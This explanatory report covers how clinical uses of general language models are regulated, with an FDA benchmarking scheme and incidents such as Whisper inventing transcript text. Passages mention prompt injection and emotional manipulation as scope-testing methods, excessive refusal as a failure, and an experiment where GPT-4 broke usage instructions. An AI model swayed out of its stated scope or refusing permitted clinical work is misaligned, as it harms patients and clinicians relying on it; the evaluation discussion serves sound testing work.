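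Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. Some were suitable for a bystander, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, and others only for a trained clinician, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis. However, their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Either the table contains an error or the researchers were too generous in judging the suggestions.

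Breaking the rules may also have been the better behaviour for GPT-4. A doctor treating a patient in anaphylaxis needs to give epinephrine immediately, and a balanced list of options would delay treatment. The experiment therefore measured whether instructions can keep a model's output inside a legal category, not whether the output was safe.

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) did not show that either model was a device, because device status depends on intended use and not on output alone. The preprint described device-like answers as violations of the FDA's requirements. The published version seems more careful, calling the answers "device-like" and acknowledging that decision support was not a stated use of the models. The result is still a problem for a company that sells a general model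 to clinicians and relies on the decision-support exclusion, since an instruction to the model would not reliably keep its answers within the exclusion's criteria.

The 2026 guidance would probably not change the emergency results much, because urgent directives still fail under it, but newer models might. The experiment tested GPT-4 and Llama-3, which are far behind current models, and no repeat appears to have been published. Newer models generally follow instructions more closely, which should make them break the rules less often. But providers also train them to recognise emergencies and respond firmly, which could make them break the rules more often.

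### The case for device approval

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, has argued since 2023 that general chatbots should not give medical advice without new safeguards. In a statement published by the trade fair MEDICA, Gilbert called them "unsafe tools when it comes to medical advice", because nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of their answers.

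In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) later applied the argument to particular products. They searched app stores and the web in November 2024 and listed 16 health applications that use language models. None was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States.

Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app from a company in Hong Kong, had an estimated five million downloads or more. Besides recording blood pressure, it offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. Users could choose among five characters, each presented as an expert in a different field of medicine, and paid for each message with credits. When users first opened the app, it displayed a disclaimer saying that it did not replace professional medical advice.

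The researchers tested the app in three conversations. When a user described chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the "cardiologist" mentioned a possible heart problem but recommended making an appointment, although the user needed immediate care. Another user reported chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, and the "internist" suggested jet lag without mentioning pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours. In the third, a user who had inherited a cancer gene hinted at suicide, and the app did not address the danger.

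Three conversations cannot establish an error rate, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the legal argument doesn't depend on how often the app was wrong. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app is a medical device because its developer claims a medical purpose for it. A disclaimer on the opening screen does not outweigh a character that introduces itself as a cardiologist and proposes treatment. The FDA has similarly said that "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. A disclaimer fails most clearly in cases like this, and it would probably fail under both US and EU law.

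Freyer, Gilbert and their colleagues have since argued, in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), that models with therapy-like functions should also be regulated as devices. They cite documented harms, including suicides. Their argument goes further than the one about the AI Doctor, because a general chatbot can behave like a therapist without being marketed as one.

### Replies to the case for approval

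#### A general tool resembles a textbook

Textbooks give advice on diagnosis and treatment, and nobody treats them as devices. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026) partly accept this comparison in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They write that models intended for general health information may fall outside device law, but that those intended to inform diagnosis or treatment probably fall under it.

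FDA Commissioner Marty Makary made a similar comparison in January 2026, telling Fox Business that if something is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", "we're not going to ...". MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that he also said the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. The remark is a good indication of how the FDA intends to use its resources, but not a legal interpretation of the exclusion.

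A general model is comparable to a textbook for only some questions. If a clinician asks how insulin needs change during pregnancy, the model gives general information, as a textbook does. If the clinician enters a patient's weight, current doses and glucose results and asks what to change, the model applies medical knowledge to one person, which no textbook can do. A general chatbot answers both kinds of question in the same text box, so the comparison cannot establish whether the whole product is a device.

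#### Knowledge of use is not intent

Model providers know that people ask their products for medical advice, but a company can know about a use without intending it. For example, a kitchen knife manufacturer knows that some customers open parcels with its knives.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by two student authors, rejects this defence for ChatGPT Health. The students argue that the FDA can consider what OpenAI knows about actual use, and that a lack of guardrails against diagnosis is part of the product's design. They do not discuss the FDA's 2021 rule that knowledge alone does not prove intent, though that rule would probably not protect ChatGPT Health. A case based only on knowledge would still be weak, because it would apply equally to search engines.

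The argument about guardrails has the same problem, since word processors don't stop anyone from writing a prescription either. Better design evidence against ChatGPT Health is that OpenAI deliberately built it to connect to medical records and explain test results.

In the EU, the defence is stronger, because the ruling in *Brain Products* supports it directly.

#### Regulating models as such would be unworkable

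Workum and colleagues' objection that separate approval for each purpose is impractical also applies here. Freyer and colleagues report similar complaints from people who want faster progress and argue that device rules slow development, raise costs and favour companies in less regulated countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) adds that the FDA should not call a tool a device if the tool falls outside the statutory definition.

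This is a good argument against requiring approval for every general model, but Freyer and colleagues mostly want approval for health applications, which have a developer, a purpose and users that a regulator can identify. UpDoc's clearance and Prof. Valmed's certification show that such products can get through the existing system. Freyer and colleagues also suggest that regulators could choose not to enforce the rules for some types of application, as the FDA does with low-risk products.

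Approval would not guarantee good evidence either. Fraser cites a review of 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, which found that 24 percent had no clinical performance study and only 2 percent of the studies were randomised trials. Devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, so the quality of the evidence behind an approval seems to matter.

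The hardest products to classify are those between an app and a bare model, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is intended for clinicians but not for a particular disease. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to authorise "generalized" decision support, perhaps by assessing the company instead of each use, though they concede that nobody knows how to show that such a broad product is safe and effective.

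In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, an approach that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supports. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

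### The pregnant patient under US and EU law

For the clinician treating a pregnant patient with type 1 diabetes, the legal position depends on which product the clinician uses and what its supplier intends it to do. One conversation does not turn a product into a medical device. The table gives the most likely answers, but no court has confirmed any of them.

| Product and function | United States | European Union |
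|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical promotion | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Product for clinicians that lists options for adjusting insulin, with guidelines to check | May qualify for the exclusion | Device |
| Product for clinicians that analyses continuous glucose readings | Device | Device |
| Product for clinicians that gives one dose for immediate use | Device | Device |
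| Product that recommends insulin doses to the patient | Device | Device |

In the United States, a routine review of the patient's insulin plan is the strongest case for the exclusion, because the clinician has time to read the guideline and the model can offer several options. If the model returns a single new dose, the provider would have to rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion. It is doubtful that this would apply, because more than one adjustment is often reasonable. If the patient has ketoacidosis, the exclusion is not available because the decision is urgent. The FDA also treats an app that calculates mealtime insulin for patients as a device, partly because it considers that decision time-critical.

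EU law has no equivalent exclusion, so software that a company promotes for treatment decisions about individual patients is a device even if a doctor reviews every answer. The manufacturer's description also affects the risk class, but Khan and Saeed point out that the software's actual influence depends on how clinicians behave. A tired doctor may copy a dose without checking it, even if the manufacturer describes it as information.

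OpenAI avoids part of this problem by offering ChatGPT for Clinicians only to clinicians licensed in the United States. A doctor in Germany would probably use the ordinary version of ChatGPT. That version, Claude and Gemini all lack a CE mark as medical devices, according to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, an article mainly about patient privacy. Device law regulates what companies sell, so it does not by itself forbid the doctor from consulting them. The article argues that clinicians are still ethically obliged to use validated tools. For this patient, that may mean using no AI tool, since UpDoc is unsuitable and Advisor Pro may be too.

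## The competence boundary and how it differs from the stated use

In the example of the pregnant patient, each product's legal position depends on what its supplier says it is for, not on whether it answers the insulin question well. A system's competence boundary separates the cases it handles to an acceptable standard from those it does not, whatever its stated use. A company has to test the system to find this boundary, though it can quickly rewrite the stated use.

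The boundary also depends on the standard each purpose requires, so the same model can be competent for triage, for example, but not for diagnosis.

| | Competent | Not competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Aidoc's device flags a spleen injury on an adult's CT scan | A sepsis alert does well in the vendor's tests but badly on one hospital's patients |
| **Not permitted** | A Gemini model correctly explains a common drug interaction to a doctor, through a service whose terms ban clinical use | UpDoc calculates insulin doses for a pregnant patient with type 1 diabetes |

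A system that is permitted for a use but not competent at it is the most dangerous for patients, because the label gives the clinician no warning. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researcher Alon Bergman says the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that predicts sepsis, shows that good performance reports from the vendor do not guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients.

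When a system is competent at a task but not permitted to do it, the clinician loses a useful answer. Clinicians who often encounter such bans may also start to ignore the bans that matter, such as UpDoc's contraindication for type 1 diabetes.

If the clinician asks ChatGPT for Clinicians the insulin question, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which column of the table applies, because OpenAI permits the question but has published no result for insulin in pregnancy. The same is true of most questions that clinicians ask general models.

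### Why testing works for a narrow device

To find the competence boundary of a narrow device, a manufacturer can start from the indication, which names the patients and the task. It collects cases from such patients, runs the device on them and compares the output with the correct answers. Aidoc tested its device this way and found a sensitivity of 97.9 percent for appendicitis, which would mean about 3 missed cases among roughly 140 positive scans. A standard calculation for a sample of that size puts the true sensitivity for similar patients between roughly 94 and 99.6 percent. The manufacturer can then split the results by age or scanner to see where the device does worse.

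This method requires a known population, a task with a checkable answer, independent cases and a model version that doesn't change. A general-purpose model used through an open text box usually meets none of these conditions.

Users can type anything, so there is no defined population to sample. If a hospital divides its questions into 200 conditions, 10 patient groups and 5 tasks, it has 10,000 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 percent for each combination would take about 300 error-free cases, or three million in total. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's similar view that, for devices that use generative AI, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

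The tasks also differ in what counts as a correct answer. A tester can check a dose conversion against a formula but can't check a treatment plan that way, so good performance on one is weak evidence of good performance on the other.

Long conversations add another problem, because each reply depends on what came before. If a model made an important error in 1 percent of replies, independently each time, a 20-reply conversation would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misreads the patient's weight early on may get every later dose wrong. Testers therefore have to sample whole conversations, and the user's side of each conversation changes with the model's replies.

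A model provider can replace the model without telling the companies and hospitals that use it, and earlier test results then describe a system no longer in use. In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics asked the FDA whether manufacturers could catch such changes by rerunning a performance test every night, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A nightly test would be an inexpensive safeguard, but it would detect only changes that affect its test cases.

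### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, contains the agency's most developed ideas on these problems. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy changes, sets no expectations for evidence in future submissions and does not address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches discussed. The paper applies only to functions that count as medical devices.

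The paper contains 26 questions and drew more than 500 public comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy may be months or years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later.

There are few precedents to draw on. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. This conflicts with UpDoc's announcement that its cleared device uses language models. The agency may not count UpDoc's device because fixed code calculates the dose, but the article does not explain the discrepancy.

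#### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on two axes, one for how independently it acts and one for the harm that a wrong output could cause.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the activity axis. Functions at the low end give information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. Functions at the second position give information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Functions at the last two positions take actions themselves, such as prescribing a drug, first under a professional's supervision and then with full autonomy.

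Functions that are equally independent can differ on the consequences axis. Innolitics reports that advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on this axis, while advice on adjusting basal insulin (the long-acting background dose) or on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high. All three functions only provide information. Similarly, a device that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. By these examples, an answer about insulin for the pregnant patient has serious potential consequences even if the model only writes text and the clinician makes the decision.

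The FDA is also considering whether risk is higher when the user is a patient or a generalist, who may be less able than a specialist to notice a wrong answer. This matters for general-purpose models if clinicians use them as they use OpenEvidence, to ask about areas outside their own specialty.

#### "Talk to your doctor"

An output can direct action without containing words such as "should" or "recommend". It becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A conversation can also start with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA is considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations rather than single replies.

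Summaries of the paper differ on how firmly the FDA holds that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such an output less directive. Innolitics presents the view as settled, Hall Render writes that the phrase "may not" help, and Crowell & Moring describes a question the agency is still considering. The more tentative versions fit a discussion paper better. The reasoning is sound either way. If an app tells a patient to add four units of insulin tonight and talk to a doctor, the patient still has a specific dose and may take it before any doctor answers.

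Covington notes that the FDA does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the two-axis grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Testing competencies instead of every input

Since nobody can test every input, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how medicine assesses clinicians. Medical schools test students on a set of competencies and then watch them at work. For a device, this would mean benchmarking (testing outside patient care with defined cases and scoring rules), followed by clinical confirmation under realistic conditions.

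The manufacturer would test the finished product as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that prompts, retrieval, safeguards, workflow and the user interface can all affect performance. Two products built on the same model can therefore have different competence boundaries. OpenAI's HealthBench scores for the bare GPT-5 model would not be enough under this rule. HealthBench Professional is closer to what the FDA describes, because OpenAI used it to test a finished product, ChatGPT for Clinicians.

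#### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would use those that suit the device's intended use and risk. The table is based on Innolitics' account.

| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation as a case develops, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, gradual drift out of scope, excessive refusal |
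| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence, including on contested or outdated information |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, missing diagnoses, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Calculation and measurement | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
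| E.4 Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe planning, recognising tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

The three safety elements have the most to do with limits. S.1 concerns emergencies, and the "AI Doctor" app that attributed chest pain to jet lag would have failed it. A device that sends everyone to the emergency department would also fail, because unnecessary visits cost money, frighten patients and lead them to ignore the advice.

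S.2 tests whether a device keeps to its stated use. The tests would include prompt injection (instructions to the model hidden in the material it reads), emotional manipulation (such as the plea from the "intern" in Weissman and colleagues' experiment), and conversations that gradually leave the device's scope. A device also fails if it refuses too much. Prof. Valmed, which refused some questions about brain death and answered others, might have trouble both keeping to its stated use and avoiding excessive refusals.

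S.3 comes closest to the competence boundary. A well-calibrated system is right about 90 percent of the time when it expresses 90 percent confidence. Deferral also requires a way to detect hard cases.

A device could pass S.2 and fail S.3. Suppose a product for adults with diabetes receives a question about a pregnant adult. The question is within its stated use, so S.2 does not require it to refuse. If it gives a firm dose that the evidence does not support, it fails S.3. The opposite can happen when a device correctly expresses low confidence about a question it should have refused as out of scope.

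Manufacturers would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. An equally independent language model could also grade the answers, which would make large tests affordable. But two models trained on similar text may share mistakes, so human experts would have to check a sample of the grades for them.

#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

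The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users. It therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody uses its output for care.
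3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. For a tool that helps clinicians adjust insulin, shadow deployment could show how often real questions concern pregnancy and whether the tool's answers agree with what the specialists did. Because no doctor acts on the output during shadow deployment, it could not show whether a tired doctor would copy a wrong dose.

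The manufacturer also has to choose what to compare the model with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The choice can change the competence boundary substantially. A model might advise on insulin in pregnancy better than a median family doctor but worse than an obstetric diabetes team. The team is the right comparison if the patient can see it tomorrow, but the family doctor may be if the nearest team is four hours away. The FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise receive, including no care, and whether to test the clinician and the device together.

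#### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks at set times and after any change to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for falling performance as patients or data change. Under a related proposal, model developers would give the agency confidential files about the underlying model.

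Innolitics, a consultancy that works for manufacturers, strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before release measures only one version on one group of patients. That is true, and a good reason to monitor every such device. But the trade would save the consultancy's clients money, while the first patients would bear more of the risk. The FDA has suggested similar trades before, but Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to make them in practice.

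### The comparison with licensing a physician

The FDA's approach borrows from people who want to treat clinical AI more like a doctor than a device. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argue that the tools should take certification exams, work under expert supervision as medical residents do, and requalify over time. They describe their proposal as "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). A national review board, rather than the FDA, might run it. Google sells the kind of model that would benefit from an alternative to device review, so Patel has a possible conflict of interest, though Blumenthal shares his view.

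Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose a more concrete way to license AI that works without close supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in a particular clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for that setting, with a defined scope and a renewal date. The scope might, for example, allow it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician.

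Such a licence would tie the stated use to measured competence more closely than today's usage policies do. Its scope would be based on what the system had shown it could do, and cases outside that scope would go to a human.

The FDA also cites work by Freyer and colleagues, who support clinician-style qualification more cautiously. According to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), they regard it as a long-term option. For the medium term, they prefer voluntary alternative routes to approval and rules that adapt as evidence from real use comes in.

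The proposals also disagree about what should be licensed. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) would have developers obtain a licence for the base model, as CHLPI explains in *FDA approval for AI isn't working*. The FDA would instead test the finished product, which is safer because a licensed model could still give bad advice inside a badly designed app.

### Objections

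#### Legal authority

The FDA's paper leaves open whether the agency would need new powers. Lenz thinks the proposed testing before release fits existing processes but the proposed monitoring may require new authority. A national licence for AI would go further and need an act of Congress, because states license doctors in the US. Bergman and colleagues ask for an act that creates a new federal office. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) add that medical boards know how to license people but may lack the expertise to assess AI.

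#### Old methods under new names

Manufacturers already have to verify that a device meets its specifications and validate that it meets users' needs. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the same two steps, and that new terms may confuse companies that have to document both. Her more important criticism is that pass marks should come from the device's design requirements, and the FDA does not explain how a manufacturer would write these for a product with open-ended output. Without such requirements, "acceptable" in the definition of a competence boundary has no fixed meaning.

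#### Weak benchmarks

The FDA names three problems with public benchmarks. The questions may have been in a model's training data, they may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, and they may not represent real patients. Private test sets held by an independent body would help with the first problem. But a manufacturer could still report one average for each element, and an average for "special populations" could hide a model's failure with pregnant patients.

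#### Whether one competence predicts another

The licensing comparison depends most on the assumption that exam results predict competence beyond the small sample of medicine an exam covers. A licence is useful only if this is true. It probably is for doctors, because a person who has mastered one field usually has the training to learn the next or to recognise the limits of their knowledge of it. Models' abilities can be much more uneven across fields.

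*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok and Gemini could find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in a public set of photographs. Narrow devices already perform this task. General models had already reached expert level on medical exams, including one in ophthalmology. GPT-4o did best, with an area under the curve of 0.83, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one 83 percent of the time. The estimate for retina specialists was 0.94.

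At a threshold chosen to catch most disease, GPT-4o found 88 percent of cases but wrongly flagged 37 percent of people without the disease. It would not have met the standard for an autonomous device. The photographs were public, so the models may have trained on them, and their performance on new photographs could be worse.

These models are now far out of date, and current ones may do much better. The study still shows that a regulator could not have inferred performance on this task from exam scores, but not that a model good at asthma questions will be bad at insulin questions, because reading a photograph is a different skill from answering a written exam.

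Licensing doctors raises the same problem. Hunt and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 30 to 40 percent of cases against the most rigorous reference standard, yet nobody tests doctors on this task before licensing them. Hunt and colleagues therefore suggest licensing general models one task at a time, with fixed prompts, inputs, outputs and thresholds, and validating each task separately. This would avoid the need to predict competence at one task from competence at another, but it would also bring back something very close to an indication for use. The clinician treating the pregnant patient would again have to look for a product whose licence covers insulin in pregnancy.

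## Incidents in which models were used beyond their stated limits

A written limit protects patients only if it reaches the people who use the model and is clear enough for them to apply. In some of four well-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, the limit did not reach users or was too vague. In others, marketing undermined the limit, or the model made mistakes at a task its developers had promoted.

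### Whisper's warning stops at the developer

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and many companies, including Nabla, have built it into their products. Nabla's assistant drafts clinical notes from the audio of consultations.

In Whisper's model card, OpenAI recommends against using the model "in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". On Whisper's Hugging Face page for developers, this sentence comes after a long series of programming examples. OpenAI also acknowledges there that Whisper may output text nobody spoke, and that the company cannot restrict a released model to its intended uses. The model's open-source licence allows commercial use, so the recommendation is not binding.

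The limit also varies with how a company obtains the model. According to The Verge's *Hospitals use a transcription tool powered by an error-prone OpenAI model* (2024), OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some high-stakes uses for customers who run Whisper on OpenAI's servers, while the card for the downloadable version only advises against them. Companies can also get Whisper from Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft's catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, advises only that the model be used "with caution in high-risk domains".

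A developer could find any of these pages, but a doctor who uses a note-drafting app has no reason to look for them. The wording would not help the doctor much anyway, because a transcript is not a decision, even though another doctor may later choose a drug based on it.

#### How often Whisper added text

An October 2024 Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits.

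The best measurements come from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments averaging 10 seconds and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They looked for extra text that differed between the two runs, then checked the results by hand.

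Whisper added invented text to 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. Thirty-eight percent of the transcriptions with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or health condition, or a false website address. Burke and Schellmann report that Whisper invented a drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", in its transcription of one recording.

A 15-minute consultation contains about 90 segments of 10 seconds. At a rate of 1.4 percent per segment, the chance of at least one invented passage would be about 72 percent if errors were independent. This may partly explain why people who inspected longer recordings reported much higher rates to the Associated Press. One researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

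The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7 percent against 1.2 percent for the others. Silence and background noise made up 41 percent of their recordings, against 15 percent for the others, and Whisper tends to add text where nobody is speaking. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly patients and people speaking a second language could face the same problem. Hospitals treat many people from all of these groups.

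These figures describe an old version of Whisper. When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, probably because of an update the month before. The recordings were also not medical visits but interviews in which people retold fairy tales or described pictures. The investigation is not independent confirmation of the study, because Schellmann worked on both.

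*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still outputs sentences for audio that contains no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a large version of Whisper did so for 87 percent of their non-speech test recordings. The error should be far less frequent in consultations, which are mostly speech.

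#### Nabla's reply

Nabla used its own version of Whisper. Its engineers Raison and Humeau replied in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that the company had spent three years and $5 million training this version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations because it knew about Whisper's weaknesses. Nabla therefore knew about OpenAI's warning, or at least the problem behind it.

Nabla (2024) then ran its model on the study's 187 segments and found no invented text. The researchers had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them in spring 2023, so the result is limited evidence of how reliable Nabla's model is. Systems from five competing companies also produced no invented text on the segments, and the updated Whisper handled 175 of them correctly. Nabla would need to test its model on a fresh sample of consultations to find the model's error rate.

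Nabla's software also splits each draft note into separate facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and the patient's context. This can catch errors made in turning the transcript into a note, but it is much less likely to catch a sentence that the speech model added, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

The doctor's review is the better safeguard. Nabla reminds users to review and edit each note, and they do so soon after the visit, while they still remember it. But Nabla stores the audio only if the clinician chooses to, the employer allows it and the patient consents. The company has a good privacy reason for this, but without a recording nobody can check what the patient said.

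Raison and Humeau add that after 9 million visits no user had reported invented text as a significant issue. But doctors can only report the errors they notice. The public evidence does not show that Nabla's notes contained invented text, but hospitals cannot reliably use that evidence to rule it out.

Switching to another speech model would not fully solve the problem. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* and found that every one had an error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may be better.

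### Pieces Technologies and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

The Texas attorney general's dispute with Pieces concerned a claim about accuracy rather than a written limit. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The attorney general found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces published the claim on its website, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), but hospitals would have found it hard to check.

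The attorney general quotes the rate of severe errors without a unit. At a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day of 200 words each, one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean one every 100 days, while one per 100,000 words would mean two every day. The rate also excludes any error that Pieces put in a milder category.

Even with a clear unit, such as a summary, the company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Checking them against patients' records would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

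The marketing also gave hospitals little reason for caution. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces offering to draft notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". The line refers only to writing the notes, but alongside an advertised error rate near zero, it could easily suggest that checking them is a formality.

#### What the settlement requires

Under the settlement the attorney general announced in September 2024, Pieces must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. It must also give customers documents about its products. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* lists their contents, including the data and models used for training, the intended purpose, information for training users, and known limitations with their risks to patients.

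Much of what Texas's settlement over generative AI in healthcare requires resembles device labeling. Texas obtained the settlement under a consumer protection law, so it did not have to decide whether the software was a medical device. The requirements run through 2029, according to Rangel (2024), *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*.

Pieces paid no penalty and denies wrongdoing. The company told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that its rate was accurate. It also objected that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that there is no common standard for classifying errors in hospital summaries.

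The last objection is reasonable, but it is also a good reason not to advertise a precise rate without explaining it. The attorney general's announcement gives no corrected figure, so outsiders still cannot tell how often the software made serious errors.

### "Basilar ganglia"

In May 2024, Google presented Med-Gemini, a family of Gemini models that it had trained further for medicine. Its researchers warned in *Advancing Biomedical Understanding with Multimodal Gemini* (2024) that general-purpose models "do not automatically work well in the medical domain", a problem Med-Gemini was meant to solve. In Google's announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Corrado and Barral (2024) gave writing radiology reports as an example of how such models could help clinicians.

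In one of the researchers' examples, the model found something on a head scan that radiologists had missed. Its report described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of brain tissue that had died some time ago from lack of blood. There is no structure called the basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia help control movement, while the basilar artery supplies the brainstem, and doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently.

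The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), none of them caught the error, and Google did not directly explain why. Experts probably corrected the word in their heads as they read. The example was also meant to show a success, which would have drawn attention to the finding rather than its name.

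Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the mistake and told Google. The company changed the word in its blog post without acknowledging the error. After Moore criticised this in public, Google restored the original output and explained in a caption that the model had learned a common transcription mistake from its training data. The paper still contained the error in August 2025.

Google maintains that the meaning of the report was unchanged and that the model found a real abnormality. Both points have some merit, since a radiologist viewing the scan would see where the damage was, but a family doctor who receives only the written report could not check. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, told The Verge that the two-letter difference was "a big deal."

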